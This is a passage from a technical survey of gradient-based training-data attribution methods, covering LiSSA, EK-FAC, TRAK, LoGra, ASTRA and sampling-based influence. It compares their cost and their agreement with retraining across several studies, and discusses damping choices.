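| Steps, at least | 150 | 2,000 |

For a language model, a single sequence usually contains more than 200 tokens, so one sequence per step is enough. Klochkov and Liu's code runs LiSSA for 7-billion-parameter models on one machine with four A100 GPUs.

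This is feasible largely because the damping is heavy. The number of steps grows as λ shrinks. With λ = 0.01, close to the value that Wang and colleagues used for the much smaller GPT-2, the same rule would give about 1.1 million steps on Mistral. Even at λ = 5, a run of 2/(ηλ) steps from zero brings the flattest directions to only about 86% of their final value.

Klochkov and Liu checked their settings on two ResNets, using 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. They compared the LiSSA scores with the PBRF, the retraining objective that the damped Gauss-Newton score approximates. The two agreed closely for some training images, and both were almost zero for others. For a third group, both were large but disagreed. Klochkov and Liu attribute this to fine-tuning that moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation. In a separate test on ResNet-18, scores from batches of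 100 or 200 settled faster than scores from batches of 10, even after averaging ten small-batch runs.

According to Wang and colleagues, LiSSA-based influence functions have done poorly in several public comparisons, sometimes worse than plain dot products. But in principle LiSSA has only solver error, while EK-FAC also makes assumptions about the structure of the matrix, so LiSSA should be more accurate than EK-FAC once it converges.

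### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces the curvature matrix with one that is easy to invert. A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to give the output s = Wa. Let d be the derivative of the log-probability with respect to s, with the label drawn from the model. The gradient with respect to W is then the outer product daᵀ, so two short vectors determine all 16.8 million entries. Wang and colleagues set out the method as follows:

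1. Ignore all curvature between different layers. The Fisher information then splits into one block per layer.
2. Write the layer's block as the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ. The Kronecker product ⊗ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix.
3. Treat a and d as independent, so that the average of the product becomes the product of the averages, A ⊗ S. A is the average of aaᵀ, and S is the average of ddᵀ.
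4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A and S. Every eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S.
5. To apply the inverse, arrange the layer's part of the test gradient as a matrix, rotate it into the eigenvectors of A and S, divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotate it back.

Step 5 takes four multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which is negligible compared with the rest of the computation. Step 4 needs more operations because their number grows with the cube of the layer's width, but it only has to run once per model.

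The independence assumption in step 3 can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and half the examples have a = 3 and d = 1 while the other half have a = 1 and d = 3. The true curvature is the average of a²d², which is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of d², which are both 5, and gets 25. If a and d are instead both 3 for half the examples and both 1 for the rest, the true curvature is 41, but K-FAC still gets 25.

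EK-FAC, which George and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the eigenvalues directly, by rotating each example's gradient into the eigenvector basis and averaging the square of each entry over the examples. In the one-weight layer this gives exactly 9 and 41. This requires another pass over the data once the eigenvectors are known, and one more stored number per weight. The 4,096 × 4,096 layer then needs 50.3 million stored numbers, three times as many as it has weights.

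The eigenvectors themselves can still be wrong. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and its input is (2, 1) or (2, −1) equally often. If the average of d² is 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, the true block is

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight 1** | 8 | 2 |
| **Weight 2** | 2 | 2 |

K-FAC and EK-FAC both give diag(8, 2). Two gradients of length 1, one along each weight, have a score of −1/6 with the true block but 0 with either approximation. EK-FAC also leaves out the curvature between layers, and it usually draws only one label per input, which adds noise. For convolutional layers, K-FAC also assumes that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated and that every position has the same statistics. More data does not reduce any of the structural errors.

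Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They restricted the calculation to the transformer's multilayer perceptrons, leaving out the attention layers. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and the test gradient was the gradient of the completion's log-probability. They fitted the factors once per model and could reuse them for every query. To avoid computing gradients for the whole training corpus, they used TF-IDF to select candidate sequences. This filter can miss a sequence that influences the completion without sharing its words, such as a translation.

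### Projecting the gradients first

Another approach shortens the gradients to a few thousand numbers and inverts a matrix of that size. TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, does this in five steps, as Park and colleagues describe:

1. Approximate the network as linear around its trained parameters. The output to explain is f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of f.
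2. Multiply each of these gradients by the same random matrix to get a vector φ with k entries.
3. Compute φ(test)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(train) · (1 − p(train)), where the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of all training examples.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest ones to exactly zero. Cross-validation against retrained models determines the cut-off.

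TRAK's matrix ΦᵀΦ gives every example's outer product a weight of 1, so it is not exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix or the empirical Fisher, even apart from the projection. In this logistic regression, the Gauss-Newton matrix weights each outer product by p(1 − p), and the empirical Fisher by (1 − p)². For an example with p = 0.99, these weights are 0.0099 and 0.0001. Park and colleagues dropped the Gauss-Newton weights because they had little effect on the scores.

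On CIFAR-10 and a language task of matching questions to answers, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as scores fitted to the outputs of retrained models, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Training the models for step 4 takes the most computation, but several checkpoints of one model can be used instead.

A full random projection that reduces the gradient of one 4,096 × 4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers needs a matrix with 68.7 billion entries. LoGra, from *What Is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), avoids this matrix by using the outer-product form of the gradient. It projects the layer's input a and output gradient d separately, for example to 64 numbers each, so their outer product has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The two projection matrices have 524,288 entries in total. LoGra keeps the influence-function formula and inverts the curvature matrix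 of the projected gradients.

Both methods lose information in two ways. First, a random projection preserves dot products only approximately. With k = 4,096, the typical error is about 1/64 of the product of the gradients' lengths, so it obscures any cosine much smaller than 0.016. Second, inverting after projection is equivalent to letting the parameters move only within the chosen k-dimensional subspace, where the curvature along each direction is a mixture of the curvatures along steep and flat directions in the full parameter space.

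An extreme case is to project the two-parameter example onto the single direction in which both parameters move equally. The curvature there is (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, and A, B and C score 0.87, 0.33 and 0.60. Dividing every score by the same number cannot change the order, so A ranks first, as it does with the identity, whereas the full inverse ranked B first.

LoGra can also choose its projection directions by principal component analysis rather than at random. Wang and colleagues warn that such projections may discard low-curvature directions, which they found essential for good scores.

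Adding dimensions does not always help. On a CIFAR-10 subset with 3,072 training images, Wang and colleagues tried TRAK with between 128 and 20,480 dimensions and got the best results with 512. One likely reason is that once the number of dimensions k reaches the number of training examples, using ΦᵀΦ can give any two different training examples a score of zero, as the undamped empirical Fisher does.

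### Refining EK-FAC with an iterative solver

LiSSA is slow because one step size has to suit every direction, while EK-FAC is fast but stops at an inexact answer. Wang and colleagues combine them in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to rescale each LiSSA step:

uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − α(P + λ′I)⁻¹[(Mₜ + λI)uₜ₋₁ − g(test)].

P is the EK-FAC matrix, λ′ is its damping and α is the step size. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution. The term in square brackets is the same as in LiSSA, so with exact matrix-vector products the solver converges only when (M + λI)u = g(test). An error in P therefore slows convergence but does not change the result.

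Suppose P in the two-parameter example is diag(50, 2) instead of diag(100, 1), so that its first entry is half the correct value and its second is double. With α = 0.8 and no damping, each step multiplies the error by −0.6 in the steep direction and by 0.6 in the flat direction. Less than 1% of the error remains after ten steps, whereas LiSSA takes 459 steps to get below 1%.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. To compare it with LiSSA on four datasets, they searched for each solver's best step size, which was always 0.01 for ASTRA but ranged from 0.01 to 1 for LiSSA. They still had to make some choices for their main experiments, setting α to 0.1λ for the multilayer perceptrons, 0.01λ for the convolutional network and λ for GPT-2, adding momentum, and reducing the step size on a schedule.

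The more accurate inverse improved the scores in almost every setting. ASTRA influence functions reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 to 0.6; EK-FAC's assumptions about convolutional layers are doubtful. On FashionMNIST, most of the benefit appeared only after averaging, so the randomness of training was probably a bigger obstacle there than error in the inverse. The training sets had between 896 and 6,144 examples, and the largest model was GPT-2, so the results do not show how much ASTRA would improve scores on a model with billions of parameters.

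Wang and colleagues consider the additional computation small, but whether it is depends on the size of the training set. On MNIST they used 200 steps with 256 images each, or 51,200 images per query, which is more than eight passes over their training set of 6,144. For a corpus of a billion sequences, the same number of steps would add relatively little computation. ASTRA can also refine SOURCE, the method that divides training into segments, but this requires a separate solve for each segment.

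### Sampling in place of inversion

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (ICLR 2026) avoids solving for u. Its method moves the parameters randomly around the trained model and records the losses. A training example and a test example get a high score if their losses tend to rise and fall together.

The two-parameter example shows why this works. Suppose random shifts δ₁ and δ₂ of the parameters are independent, with variances 1/100 and 1, the inverses of the two curvatures. The test loss changes by about 10δ₁ + δ₂, the loss on A by 8δ₁ and the loss on B by 3δ₂. The covariance with the test loss is then 10 × 8/100 = 0.8 for A and 3 for B, which are the scores given by the inverse matrix. The shifts are large along flat directions and small along steep ones, so the covariance already includes the division by curvature.

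To produce such shifts in a network, the method uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

θ ← θ − (ε/2)[(nβ/m) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + noise with variance ε.

The sum runs over a batch of m training examples. β sets the strength of the pull towards low training loss, γ sets the strength of the pull back to the trained parameters θ*, and ε is the step size. After each step the method computes the loss on every candidate training example and every query, and at the end it calculates the covariances. The method needs no per-example gradients and works for any differentiable architecture, while EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. The losses can also be computed per token, so one run can score every pair of tokens.

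The paper mostly shows correlations instead of covariances, because a few examples with highly variable losses can dominate the raw scores. If the losses are nearly linear and the distribution is close to normal, this correlation is the whitened cosine.

In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the sampled scores predicted retraining about as well as EK-FAC, and slightly better when the set of training examples to score was small. Both did better than TRAK and raw gradient products. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, EK-FAC did better than the sampled scores. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

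Which method is faster depends on the model. For the image network, with about two million parameters, EK-FAC was around five times faster than sampling. For the largest Pythia models tested, sampling was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory when scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. That comparison favors sampling, because so few scores can't make up for the time spent fitting EK-FAC. It also measured only time and memory, because retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so it doesn't show whether the two methods' scores predict retraining equally well.

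The scaling experiment used 2,000 draws, each requiring a forward pass over every candidate. Even if the draws were independent, a correlation estimated from 2,000 draws would have a standard error of about 0.02, and successive draws in a chain are not independent. Weak influences are therefore hard to tell from zero. The presentation slides give the current limits as about 50 million tokens and 3 billion parameters, and list the choice of settings as an open question. Not knowing how to set β and γ is a more serious problem than having a solver that is hard to tune, because β and γ define the distribution and so change what the score measures.

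### What the identity saves

The table compares what each method requires beyond computing the gradients or losses of the training examples. The counts for LiSSA come from Klochkov and Liu's settings, and the counts for ASTRA and sampling come from the experiments above.

| Method | Before the first query | For each query | Numbers stored | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | Nothing | None | None |
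| LiSSA | Estimates of trace and largest eigenvalue | 150 to 2,000 curvature products | A few vectors as long as the gradient | Damping, step size, batch size, steps |
| EK-FAC | Passes over the data, eigendecompositions | Four matrix products per layer | 50.3 million for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer | Damping, size of the fitting sample |
| ASTRA | Same as EK-FAC | 200 to 300 curvature products | Same as EK-FAC, plus a few vectors | Those of EK-FAC and LiSSA |
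| TRAK | Several trained models, projected gradients | One small linear solve per model | k² per model, plus k per training example | Dimensions, number of models, threshold |
| LoGra | Projected gradients | One small linear solve | k² per projected matrix, plus k per training example | Dimensions, projection, damping |
| Sampling | Nothing | About 2,000 draws, shared by all queries in a run | One loss per draw and example | β, γ, step size, number of draws |

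The identity needs no tuning, but finding the top examples for a query still requires comparing it with the gradient of every candidate in the training data. Suppose a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. A LiSSA solve for Mistral with 2,000 steps of one sequence each then takes as much compute as 10,000 forward passes, while computing the gradients of a million sequences takes as much as three million. For a single query, dropping the inverse would therefore save about 0.3% of the compute.

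One scan can serve many queries, but LiSSA and ASTRA need a separate solve for each. A thousand LiSSA solves would take more than three times as much compute as the scan. EK-FAC avoids most of this computation by reusing its factors across queries.

To avoid repeating the scan for later queries, one has to store the gradients. At four bytes per number, each gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes, so a million examples would take 28 petabytes. Reducing each gradient to 4,096 numbers would bring the total down to about 16 gigabytes. The index can still be very large for a whole pretraining corpus. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that TrackStar, a refinement of TRAK for language models, needs up to 87 terabytes.

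Users of Grad-Dot who want fast repeated queries therefore have the same reason to project the gradients as users of influence functions. Once the gradients are projected to 4,096 dimensions, inverting the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations, less than one forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over a few hundred tokens. Using the identity instead saves almost no computation, so the remaining reasons to prefer it are its lack of settings to tune and the quality of its scores.

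## Comparisons against retraining

Once the gradients are projected, using a curvature matrix adds little computation, so the choice between it and Grad-Dot depends mostly on which gives better scores. The standard measure of how well a method forecasts retraining is the LDS, the rank correlation between the method's forecasts and the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data.

### TRAK with and without its matrix

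In 2023, Park and colleagues removed the parts of TRAK one at a time. They used ResNet-9 classifiers trained on CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10) and projected the gradients to 2,000 dimensions. The full method reached an LDS of 0.499. Removing the inverse matrix lowered this to 0.056, while removing the factor 1 − p, which gives more weight to training examples that the model is unsure about, lowered it only to 0.391.

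Both versions use the same networks, gradients and projection, so the matrix alone accounts for the gap. Park and colleagues used CIFAR-2 as their main test bed while designing TRAK, which may have favoured the full version but is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

The experiment doesn't show that a more faithful curvature matrix is always better. TRAK's matrix leaves out the weights p(1 − p) that would make it a Gauss-Newton matrix. Putting them back lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.403, although the paper's main text describes their effect as small. One possible reason for the drop is that TRAK uses no damping. The weights are close to zero for examples the model fits well, so including them can make some eigenvalues very small and their inverses very large.

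The same paper compares TRAK with older methods, in which the identity and the Hessian perform about equally badly. The table gives the LDS, with the number of trained models used for each score in brackets. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

| Data and network | TRAK | TracIn (identity) | Influence function (Hessian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 0.203 (5) | 0.056 (100) | – |
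| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.271 (20) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.416 (10) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.188 (100) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

The confidence intervals of TracIn and the influence function overlap on CIFAR-10 and QNLI. They don't overlap on ImageNet, but the influence function used 20 models there and TracIn used one.

We can learn little about the Hessian from these numbers, because the influence function used only the gradients of the last layer. With more layers, the LiSSA solver diverged or ran out of memory. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer's features and averaged over 100 models, its LDS fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. They add that a last-layer version based on a single model reached only 0.006. On CIFAR-10 and QNLI, the influence function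 in the table also used only last-layer gradients and a single model.

They also tuned the two baselines unequally. For the influence function, they took a damping of 0.01 from earlier work and increased the number of solver steps until the scores improved. For TracIn, they projected the gradients to between 500 and 1,000 dimensions. A random projection to 500 dimensions typically changes the cosine between two gradients by about 0.045, which is enough to hide weak similarities.

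In more recent benchmarks with better inverses, methods that use curvature usually outperform raw gradient products. Examples include the CIFAR-10 tests of the Bayesian influence function (2026) and the SOURCE experiments on fully trained models (2024).

### Which approximation costs the most

Hong and colleagues tested whether more accurate curvature improves attribution further, using networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. Their dataset, Digits, has 1,797 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. They used 1,617 for training and 179 as queries. For each setting, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained 50 networks on each half. They averaged the outputs of those 50 networks to reduce the effect of randomness in training.

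The comparison covered five preconditioners: the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, a block Gauss-Newton matrix that leaves out curvature between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Each one after the Hessian simplifies the one before it.

The networks use tanh activations instead of ReLU because ReLU would hide part of the effect of leaving out the network's own curvature. In a ReLU network with one weight in each of two layers, w₂ · max(0, w₁x), the output is linear in each weight when the other is fixed, except at the kink. Its second derivatives within each layer are therefore zero, and only the mixed derivative remains. In a ReLU network, the block-diagonal parts of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix are the same, so any method that treats the layers separately is unaffected by the omission.

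The LDS generally fell with each simplification, although the Hessian's lead over the Gauss-Newton matrix was sometimes negligible. Hong and colleagues divided the total fall in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC among the four simplifications to find which contributed most. They did the same with the approximation error, which is how far a training gradient ends up from its original value after being multiplied by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian. The table gives both shares in per cent for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

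| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 2.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Gauss-Newton to block Gauss-Newton | 6.7 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 26.3 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Block Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 58.1 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

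These percentages are shares of the drop in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC, not percentage points of LDS. If K-FAC's LDS were 0.10 below the Hessian's, a 72% share would be 0.072. The total drop also shrinks with training, because the five methods end up with similar LDS, so the 5% share at 1,000 epochs is a very small difference in LDS.

After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix causes only 3.5% of the error in the matrix but 72% of the LDS loss. Going from block Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC causes 29.6% of the error but slightly raises the LDS. So although a more accurate matrix usually gives a higher LDS, the size of an error is a poor guide to how much it lowers the LDS. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the Hessian's residual term, which makes up a much larger fraction of the Hessian early in training than late. This is consistent with the fall, from 72% to 5%, in the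 share of the LDS loss caused by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix.

Every method matched retraining less closely in deeper networks. In these networks, interactions between parameters in different layers account for more of the curvature, and the block-diagonal methods ignore these interactions. The Kronecker-factored eigenvectors also match the true ones less well. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues but keeps its eigenvectors, so it recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

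In their abstract, Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the loss in influence quality to K-FAC's eigenvalues. Their tables support this for the error in most settings, but the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC never accounts for more than 46% of the loss in LDS. The shares also vary a lot between similar networks. With one layer and 100 epochs, the step to block Gauss-Newton accounts for 9% of the LDS loss at a width of 16 and 47% at a width of 32. Hong and colleagues describe the uncertainty as considerable for short training and deep networks, and the 72% comes from an eight-layer network trained for 10 epochs.

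The treatment of small eigenvalues is another limitation. Damping would blur the differences between the matrices, so Hong and colleagues inverted every eigenvalue with an absolute value above 0.0001 and set the rest to zero. They tried no other cut-off. A direction can therefore get a weight of up to 10,000. Ten epochs with batches of 32 take about 500 steps, and the step size falls from 0.03 to zero on a cosine schedule, averaging 0.015, so the step sizes add up to about 7.6. According to the unrolled formula from the section on the identity, no direction with positive curvature should then get a weight above 7.6. Even after 1,000 epochs, the limit would be about 760. The five matrices might rank differently, or differ less, if each had damping suited to the length of training.

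The main comparison also omits the identity baseline, Grad-Dot, so it shows that the Hessian beats K-FAC on these networks but not whether K-FAC beats Grad-Dot. The networks are tiny, and none are convolutional networks or transformers.

### How damping changes the LDS

Damping may explain some of the weak results for curvature. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of six attribution methods on a multilayer perceptron for MNIST, a ResNet-9 for CIFAR-2 and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. It computed the LDS from 50 retrained models. In one test, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions computed with conjugate gradient.

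The default λ varies widely between methods. Wang, Deng and colleagues list 0 for TRAK, 0.00001 for a last-layer influence function with an explicit inverse, 0.001 for LiSSA and LoGra, and 0.01 for conjugate gradient. Rankings from a benchmark that keeps these defaults may therefore reflect the choice of λ as much as differences between the methods. The best settings also differed between datasets, so a value copied from another paper still needs tuning.

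The same study also explains why larger projections can hurt TRAK. Park and colleagues found that projecting to more dimensions first raises the LDS and then lowers it, even though a larger projection preserves the gradients better. They suspected that a small projection acts as regularization. Wang, Deng and colleagues confirmed that TRAK does badly at 8,192 dimensions when the damping λ is low, but found that the larger projection gives the better LDS when λ is tuned. Adding dimensions brings the projected matrix closer to singular, which makes damping more important. The result probably also applies to the ASTRA experiments, in which TRAK was tested with up to 20,480 dimensions and did best with 512.

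Wang, Deng and colleagues show theoretically that, for influence functions with the empirical Fisher as preconditioner, increasing the damping λ from zero raises the LDS, up to some value of λ, for most test examples that resemble the training data. Their proof replaces the rank correlation in the LDS with a Pearson correlation over all subsets of a given size, and it needs technical assumptions that they acknowledge don't always hold exactly. Some damping plausibly helps because the undamped empirical Fisher can reduce the scores between different training examples to zero.

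#### Choosing λ without retraining

Tuning λ for the LDS requires the retrained models that influence functions are supposed to make unnecessary. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore propose a rule that uses only the trained model. Let g be the test gradient, F the empirical Fisher, and

tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g, for k = 1, 2, 3.

One computes ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃) for each candidate λ, averages it over some test examples, and picks the λ whose average is closest to 0.5.

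ξ measures how evenly the relevance score weights the eigendirections. Direction j gets the weight 1/(μⱼ + λ), and ξ is the mean of these weights divided by their root mean square. In both averages, a direction counts in proportion to aⱼ²μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ), where aⱼ is the test gradient's component along it. ξ is 1 when all the weights are equal, as they are with the identity, and close to zero when a few directions have much larger weights than the rest.

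Take the two-parameter example, with F = diag(100, 1) and the test gradient (10, 1):

| λ | ξ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The rule gives λ = 2, which strongly damps the flat direction (eigenvalue 1) and barely damps the steep one. B still ranks first, but by much less than without damping.

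Wang, Deng and colleagues chose the value 0.5 from experience rather than deriving it from the theorem, and they report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well. They tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer trained on piano music. The resulting λ generally gave a much better LDS than no damping and was often close to the best λ. The rule also worked for TRAK. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, such as the median, did not work consistently.

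In these experiments, the LDS usually rose with λ to a single peak and then fell. Since very heavy damping gives the same ranking as Grad-Dot, a peak at moderate λ suggests that a well-damped matrix gives a higher LDS than the identity. The evidence is indirect, because the largest λ tested may still be too small to make the inverse close to the identity.

Some influence estimates are more sensitive to damping than others. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports the correlation with retraining for four EK-FAC-based estimates of group effects, using two-layer networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST. As the damping λ rose from 0.005 to 0.1, the correlation hardly changed for two of the estimates. It was less stable for the other two, and for one of them it fell noticeably at larger λ on MNIST. This range covers only a factor of 20 and leaves out the very small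 values at which Wang, Deng and colleagues found the worst results.

Poor tuning therefore explains some of the weak results for curvature, but probably not those of the influence-function baseline in the TRAK paper. That baseline already used a damping of 0.01, and its weak results are more likely due to using only the last layer and a small number of models.

### When only the final model is available

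Many people who use a model did not train it and may have only its final parameters, without the training code or earlier checkpoints. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that these users can measure how sensitive the final model is to a training example, but not how much the example contributed to it, because that would require going back to the start of training.

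They train the model further, with and without the example, and compare the test losses. Most networks stop training before they converge, so further training would change them anyway, and the comparison removes those changes. They repeat each run with 100 random orders of the data and average the results. To leave out an example, they subtract its loss, divided by n, from the loss of every batch.

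Several gradient-based scores can be derived by approximating this procedure. If the training loss is replaced with its linear approximation and distance from the current parameters is penalized, the predicted effect of leaving out an example is proportional to Grad-Dot. Including the curvature of the loss gives the damped influence function instead. The derivation also holds for non-convex losses and unconverged models, but an unconverged model requires an extra term that existing influence methods omit.

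Wei and colleagues compared eight methods:

- Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos;
- influence functions with the Gauss-Newton matrix, computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA;
- LiSSA with the full Hessian;
- EK-FAC;
- TRAK with a single model;
- DataInf, which approximates the inverse of an average matrix by averaging the inverses.

The experiments used two-layer perceptrons on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The measure of agreement for each test example was the cosine between a method's scores for 50 or 100 training examples and the effects measured by retraining. Rank correlations gave similar results.

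Grad-Dot was among the best methods after a little further training, but its agreement with the measured effects declined as training continued. Grad-Cos was generally worse, as expected if the length of the training gradient carries information about the size of the effect. Agreement for conjugate gradient and LiSSA remained steady for longer and sometimes improved, but never reached Grad-Dot's early peak. EK-FAC matched or beat LiSSA on some datasets and did worse on others, while single-model TRAK did badly. Agreement was much lower for all the methods on CIFAR-10 and the film reviews.

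The early success of Grad-Dot and its later decline match the unrolled formula. After a few steps, every direction has about the same weight, and later the weights move towards the inverse of the curvature. The formula also suggests why the influence functions did not do better at the start. Wei and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for conjugate gradient and LiSSA at every length of further training, because it worked better than 0.001. If the loss is averaged over the dataset, λ = 0.01 suits training whose step sizes add up to 100. For much shorter training, λ should be much larger, and the scores would then be close to Grad-Dot. Wei and colleagues note that λ could interpolate between Grad-Dot and influence-function scores, but in this experiment they didn't test damping that changes with the length of training.

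DataInf behaved like Grad-Dot even though it includes a curvature matrix. The cosine between their scores was usually above 0.95. The algebra explains this. For a single training gradient g, the damped inverse is

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − ggᵀ/(‖g‖² + λ)).

Averaging over the training set gives the identity minus a matrix whose eigenvalues sum to less than 1. If this reduction is spread evenly over 100 directions, each direction's weight falls by less than 1%. A true inverse of the average matrix could reduce many directions' weights almost to zero.

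LiSSA with the full Hessian was consistently worse than LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian's negative eigenvalues are a likely cause. If an eigenvalue is −0.5 and the damping λ is 0.01, a LiSSA step of size 0.01 multiplies the error in that direction by 1.0049, so after 1,000 steps the error is about 130 times as large.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Detecting wrong labels is a common test for attribution methods because it needs no retraining. The test usually ranks training examples by their self-scores. Hong and colleagues cite Zhu and Cangelosi's 2025 paper, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, as a study of the errors of LiSSA and EK-FAC that focuses on this task.

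Success at this task says little about whether a score can forecast retraining. In binary logistic regression, the gradient is the residual r times the input x, so an example's score with itself is

r² · xᵀM⁻¹x.

The matrix affects only the second factor, while a wrong label mostly affects the first, r². If the model gives a flipped label a probability of 0.01, r² is 0.98. If it gives a correct label a probability of 0.9, r² is 0.01. The correctly labelled example can rank higher only if its second factor is more than 98 times as large. Using very different matrices may therefore reveal about the same wrong labels.

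When the preconditioner changes the ranking, the change can be for better or worse. Multiplying by an inverse matrix enlarges gradient components in directions that few examples share. This helps if a flipped label has a gradient unlike any other, but it also raises the self-scores of rare, correctly labelled examples. After long training, the network may have memorized the wrong labels, so their residuals are small too. Scores from early checkpoints then have an advantage whatever the preconditioner, which may partly explain why TracIn beat influence functions in the TracIn paper's label-noise experiment.

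The LDS depends instead on the scores between different examples, including their signs. A method can rank self-scores well and still get these other scores wrong. Park and colleagues warn that results on such tasks may depend too much on each task's details, and Wang, Deng and colleagues say that such tasks evaluate a method only partially.

### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in what the scores have to predict and in how they treat small eigenvalues.

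| Study | Measured effect | Networks | Damping | Result for the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, removing TRAK's parts | Training from scratch on random halves | ResNet-9 | None | Far worse than with the matrix |
| Hong and colleagues | Training from scratch on random halves | Tanh perceptrons | None, but an eigenvalue cut-off | Not in the main comparison |
| Wang, Deng and colleagues | Training from scratch on random subsets | Perceptron, ResNet-9, GPT-2 and others | Varied widely | Included through TracIn |
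| Wei and colleagues | Further training without one example | Perceptrons, ResNet-9, BERT | 0.01 for conjugate gradient and LiSSA | Among the best at first, then declining |

The results conflict most sharply on TRAK, which beats raw gradient products by a wide margin in Park and colleagues' experiments but loses to them in Wei and colleagues'. The length of training explains part of the difference. A model trained from scratch has time to respond to small curvatures, so the inverse helps more than it does after a short period of further training. The number of models also matters, because Park and colleagues average TRAK over many models, while someone with only the final model has one. With a single model, TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 fell to 0.096. Both studies also used TRAK without damping, which may hurt it more without averaging to reduce the noise.

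Results also conflict on the full Hessian, which did best in Hong and colleagues' study but worse than the Gauss-Newton matrix in Wei and colleagues'. Hong and colleagues computed every eigenvalue and inverted the matrix directly, so a negative eigenvalue could give a direction the wrong sign but could not make the calculation diverge. LiSSA, which is iterative, can diverge when an eigenvalue is negative. The Hessian's advantage in small networks may therefore be real but unavailable to anyone who needs an iterative solver.

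The studies also disagree about which checkpoint to use. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.100 with models trained for one epoch to 0.308 with models trained for 25. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that more training sometimes lowered the LDS, and that stopping after five epochs worked best for the perceptron on MNIST but badly for the ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is that gradients shrink as a model fits its training data, which would happen sooner on MNIST.

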